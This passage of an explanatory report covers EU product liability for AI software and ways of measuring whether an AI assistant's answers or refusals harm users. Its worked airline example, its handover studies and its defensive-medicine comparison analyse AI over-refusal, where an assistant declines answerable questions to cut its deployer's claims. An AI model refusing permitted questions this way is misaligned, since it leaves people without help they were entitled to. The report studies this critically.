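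No contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person. A warning alone does not avoid it, because the test is the safety the public is entitled to expect. But the Directive leaves claims between the companies largely to national law. If the chain pays the customer €500,000 and then seeks a contribution from the developer, the developer may cite its cap of 12 months' fees. The chain would then bear most of the loss, even if the model was the main cause.

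Updates can extend a company's liability. Under the Directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market, but not if the cause was software within its control, including an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. Like the American rule on later repairs, this reduces the fear that a repair will count as an admission.

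An assistant launched before 9 December 2026 can also come under the new rules if its maker *substantially modifies* it afterwards. Where no specific safety rule defines that term, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and must change the hazard or increase the risk. Correcting the pharmacy's opening hours would not count, but adding dose recommendations to an assistant built to give opening hours surely would.

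The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. The court must also presume a defect or causal link that the injured person shows is likely, if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. The company may rebut either presumption, for example with its logs and test results.

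However, the Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a passenger in Moffatt's position could not use it. Nor could someone whose only injury is a damaged reputation.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped claimants prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already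 has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

The new Directive already covers van Sparrentak's example, since it applies to software that physically injures someone. The AI Act does not fill the remaining gap, because it regulates how companies build and use AI systems and gives people harmed by them no general right to compensation. A European passenger who loses €600 because an airline's chatbot misstated a refund rule still has to rely on contract law, consumer law or proof that the airline was careless.

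## Measuring whether users are harmed less

Claims are a poor measure of harm, because in the airline example only 2% of people who get a wrong answer make a claim. People who get no answer are even less likely to claim, because they have no false statement to complain about.

The number of claims can also change while harm stays the same. If the airline adds a "report this answer" button and the share of misled passengers who claim doubles to 4%, its bill doubles although the assistant is no worse. Claims are also slow: Moffatt won 15 months after reading the chatbot's reply, and an airline relying on claims could have misled customers all that time without noticing.

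### The airline's assistant at three settings

Suppose the airline ranks its 100,000 monthly questions by the assistant's confidence and considers declining the least certain 20,000 or 60,000. As before, a right answer is worth $3, a wrong one costs $60, a refusal costs $2 and the claim rate is 2%.

| | Answers everything | Declines 20,000 | Declines 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95,000 | 78,500 | 39,600 |
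| Wrong answers | 5,000 | 1,500 | 400 |
| Value of right answers | $285,000 | $235,500 | $118,800 |
| Loss from wrong answers | −$300,000 | −$90,000 | −$24,000 |
| Cost of refusals | $0 | −$40,000 | −$120,000 |
| **Users' net position** | **−$15,000** | **+$105,500** | **−$25,200** |
| **Claims the airline pays** | **$6,000** | **$1,800** | **$480** |

(The net positions leave out compensation, which is why the first is −$15,000 and not the −$9,000 given earlier.)

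An airline that looked only at claims would decline 60,000 questions, because that setting has the smallest claims bill, but its customers would be worse off than if it had answered every question.

The 20,000 questions the AI is least certain about account for 3,500 of its 5,000 errors, so 17.5% of its answers to them would be wrong. Answering one of these questions costs the user $8.03 on average, compared with $2 for declining. The next 40,000 questions account for only 1,100 errors, or 2.75%. Answering one of those gains the user $1.27 on average, but declining still costs $2.

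Which of the three settings is best depends heavily on the assumed costs. Declining 20,000 is best if a wrong answer costs between about $26 and $179. Below that range, answering everything is best, and above it, declining 60,000 is. Answering everything is also best if a refusal costs more than $8.03.

The calculation also assumes that the confidence score finds errors well. If the score were useless, the 20,000 declined questions would contain only their proportional share of errors, leaving 4,000 wrong answers. Users would end up $52,000 down, far worse than with no refusals, but the claims bill would still fall by a fifth, to $4,800, so a drop in claims doesn't even show that the score works.

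The weakest assumption is that a refusal costs a passenger only $2. Suppose every refused passenger asks another company's chatbot, which gets these difficult questions wrong as often as the airline's does. Each passenger then loses $2 from the refusal and an average of $8.03 from the other chatbot's answer, and users' net position falls to −$55,000. The airline still pays only $1,800, because the other company gave those wrong answers. With these figures, declining the questions would be worse for users than answering them if more than three-quarters of refused passengers did this.

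### What to measure

The deployer should measure the average gain or loss per person who asked, including people it refused or left waiting. In the example, where each person asks one question, the average is a loss of $0.15 when the assistant answers everything, a gain of $1.06 when it declines 20,000 questions and a loss of $0.25 when it declines 60,000.

An airline already has some of the data needed to measure this. It can find every logged-in passenger who asked about bereavement fares, check which of them qualified for the reduction, and count how many of those received it. The method works whatever the assistant replied, so a passenger who paid full fare after the assistant declined to answer counts the same as one it misled.

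Many questions leave no such trace, so the airline has to ask a random sample of the people who asked them what they did next. They may have found the rule elsewhere, telephoned, guessed or given up, and how much money and time they lost depends on which they did.

The airline should report large losses separately, because an average can hide them. One passenger's loss of $6,000 adds only six cents to the average loss over 100,000 people. The measure also leaves out people whom a false answer defames, because they never asked anything. To find these cases, the airline needs complaints from people who aren't users and test questions about named people.

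### Study designs and what they miss

A *randomised rollout* gives the clearest comparison. The airline assigns each passenger at random to one threshold, keeps them on it, and compares what the groups gained or lost. With the example's figures, it would need the outcomes of about 1,350 passengers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between answering everything and declining 20,000 questions. The groups must be this large because a few $60 losses move the average a lot.

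Even a trial of that size would probably miss a dangerous answer that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. It can also understate the delay that refusals cause if refused passengers go to staff. Both groups share a queue, so extra handovers from one group also lengthen the wait for the other, which shrinks the measured difference between them.

With a *staggered introduction*, the airline could change the threshold on its French site in March, its German site in April and its Polish site in May, comparing each with the sites that have not yet changed. This suits changes that affect a whole service, such as new staffing. But a strike at a French airport in March could look like an effect of the threshold, and three sites are too few to average out such events.

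*Follow-up of refused users* is the only one of these designs that directly targets the people missing from the claims records, but many of them won't reply. Suppose the airline writes to 1,000 refused passengers, and the 200 who answer lost an average of $2 each. If the 800 who don't answer lost an average of $10 each, the true average is $8.40, which is high enough to make declining those questions worse than answering them. The airline also needs a comparison group, since some refused passengers would have lost money whatever the assistant did.

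An *audit with test questions* is cheap, and the tester knows the right answers. In one such audit, which *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, ChatGPT Health recommended too little care for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. Such figures depend partly on how the tester asks the questions, as *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues for consumer health chatbots.

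Audits also can't measure what people do after reading a reply. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations, in which a suicidal user repeatedly turned down suggestions to seek help and then changed the subject. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through nearly all ten refusals, but asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. GPT-5.6 Luna asked in 90.7% of its replies at that stage. The four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help, but rarely recommended outside help. No real person took part, so a deployer cannot use the results to determine which approach would keep more people alive.

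### People using chatbots for medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the closest large experiment on what people do with a chatbot's advice, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked them to choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and to name the conditions they suspected. Some participants used one of three 2024 models. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's.

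| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models on their own | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the people with chatbots, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a correct condition. Part of the problem was that people left out information the model needed, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer.

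No group in this experiment used a chatbot that refused to answer, but the control group is a rough guide to what refused users might do if they turned to their usual sources. It did no worse than the groups that used chatbots. For these ten problems and these models, a refusal that sent people to a good health website might therefore have done them very little harm.

Current models are much better, which may have changed the results. But the 2024 models could already answer correctly in most cases, so more medical knowledge alone may not help users much. A model that asked users for the missing symptoms might help more. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results barely predicted which problems real people would get wrong. A deployer that tests its assistant only on simulated customers could therefore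 badly underestimate the harm.

### What happens when the system withholds advice

People may behave differently after an AI declines to answer than if they had never asked it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 American hospital clinicians. Each read nine cases of severe breathing trouble and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. They had no AI for the first three. For the other six, some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers the predictions that the system would hide.

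| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI shows its prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI withholds its prediction | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its normal level but left clinicians missing as many needed treatments as when the AI misled them. Some may have taken the lack of a pneumonia prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the study was too small to establish that difference. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline in performance.

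Similarly, if an airline's assistant explains the baggage rules and then declines to discuss refunds, a passenger may wrongly conclude that no refund is available.

A refusal can also change how people treat later answers. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For about half of the people, the AI withheld advice on two of the earlier decisions. Everyone got advice on the last two. On those, people who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the AI's choice 53.3% of the time if it had withheld advice earlier and 38.2% of the time if it had always given advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

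The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of silence, because where one group got no advice, the other was advised to switch to an equally good option. Confident people in the second group may have grown tired of pointless second-guessing, in which case the silences themselves had no effect. The main outcome was also whether people took the advice, not how much money they would have lost. Still, a deployer that stops measuring once a question is refused could miss an effect on later questions.

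Neither experiment involved customers with their own money or health at stake. No published study appears to have randomly assigned real users of a public chatbot to stricter or looser refusal thresholds and measured what they lost. There is therefore no good estimate for any service of the cost of a refusal, the central figure in the airline example.

### Handovers and restrictions in real services

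Handovers have better field evidence, though it comes from 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Of 647 customer service workers, 302 supervised an AI agent that handled their standard chats, and they took over from it when needed. The other 345 handled every chat themselves.

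The AI agent cut the average length of standard chats by 16.8%. Customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within seven days, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The result depended on why a person took over.

| Reason for the handover | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Software found the problem was beyond the AI | No clear change | No clear change |
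| Software detected a frustrated customer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker stepped in first | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

The changes are relative to similar chats that a person handled from the start. Workers who took over from the AI after a customer had become frustrated replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues conclude that such handovers come too late. That is plausible, but Alibaba did not assign the reasons for handover at random. The researchers matched each chat to one with similar characteristics, but the matched customers may not have been equally hard to please. Some of the 6-point increase may therefore be due to differences between customers rather than the timing of the handover.

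Neither measure captures harm very well. Customers rated only 17% of the chats. Repeat contact misses customers who gave up or believed a wrong answer. A passenger who was told a false refund rule, for example, has no reason to return until the airline rejects the claim. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), another field experiment at Alibaba, counts only customers who return within three days, which would miss even more of these customers.

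Restrictions can hurt people who have come to depend on a system. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 cases in which companies shut down or limited AI companions, half of them for safety or legal reasons. One was Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chats. The researchers compared Reddit posts before and after 19 of these events and found immediate rises in expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. Several kinds of distress rose more when the company offered no help with the change, such as a way to export old conversations. Companies offered no such help in 22 of the 30 cases.

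These results probably overstate the average harm of a restriction. Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or it provoked a documented negative reaction. Upset users are also more likely to post, and a teenager whom the restriction protected has nothing to report. Still, the study shows that a safety measure can distress users, so a deployer should count that distress when judging whether the measure worked.

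### Where refused users go

Little research follows people after a refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal. One switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which "could guide me somehow". Another accepted that the machine was trying to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me". A third was angry at first but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help, adding that he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

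The interviews show that each of these reactions occurs, but not how common it is. They also cast doubt on a flat $2 figure, because the same referral was useful to a man near a crisis centre but not to a disabled woman who avoided crisis lines because she feared the police would turn up.

There is even less evidence on whether users switch to another AI tool. *Beyond Code* (2025) used one country's temporary ban on ChatGPT to study software developers, and found no sign that many of them moved to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. But there were hardly any general-purpose alternatives at the time. When one chatbot refuses a question today, a user can paste it into another within seconds, and no study appears to have measured how many do so or whether the second answer is right.

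A deployer could find out where refused users went instead, at modest cost, by asking a sample of them the next day. It could also test the likely alternatives by removing personal details from the questions it declined, putting them to other popular chatbots and having staff mark the answers. If the chatbots got most of them right, the deployer could worry less about where those users went, though it should also ask why its own assistant had to decline.

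### Defensive medicine

Medicine is the best-studied example of how liability changes the help people get. Doctors practice *defensive medicine* when they choose care to avoid a lawsuit rather than to do what is best for the patient. *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation* separates a *positive* form, such as ordering extra tests, from a *negative* form, such as refusing to perform risky procedures.

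In a survey of 889 Israeli specialists by Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues (2012), in *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, 60% said they practised defensive medicine. Its effect on spending looks smaller than that figure suggests. Katz (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, estimates that it accounts for about 2.8% of American health costs. He adds that doctors overestimate their own risk and that their fears rarely match how strict their state's law is.

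Studies of changes in the law are more informative than surveys. Kessler and McClellan (1996) looked at elderly Americans with serious heart disease. Where states directly limited doctors' liability, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers cannot sue over negligent care but their families can. Immunity from lawsuits seemed to reduce spending on hospital stays by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

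Doctors don't always respond to changes in liability, however. Waxman and colleagues (2014) studied Texas, Georgia and South Carolina after each had made it much harder to sue emergency doctors. The doctors ordered no fewer scans in any of the three states, which fits Katz's point that their fear of being sued doesn't change with the law.

Lower liability may also increase harm. Zabinski and Black (2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after five states capped the damages patients could win. Most other research finds no such effect. In a review by Mello and colleagues (2020), 15 of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics found no link with liability risk. But a hospital could become more careless in many ways before its death rate changed. The evidence that liability pressure leads to extra tests is stronger than the evidence that it protects patients, though it would be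 rash to conclude that it protects nobody.

A chatbot's refusal resembles negative defensive medicine, which is much harder to study. Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed specialists in high-risk fields in Pennsylvania, and 42% said they had restricted their practice because of liability, for example by avoiding patients with complicated problems. Hospital records cover the patients who were treated, so researchers can learn little from them about what happened to patients a surgeon turned away. The reassuring results on spending and deaths are therefore weak evidence about the effects of refusals, the kind of caution that matters most for chatbots.

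Deployers also have more reason than doctors to be too cautious. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan usually bills an insurer, and the patient still gets care. A deployer that declines a question saves the cost of answering it and leaves the user without an answer. Doctors decide case by case and change their habits slowly, whereas a deployer can change its threshold for declining and affect every user the same day. A bad threshold is therefore more dangerous than a doctor's bad habit, but also far easier to study. An airline could randomly assign two thresholds to its passengers at short notice, whereas researchers studying doctors had to wait for legislatures to change malpractice law.
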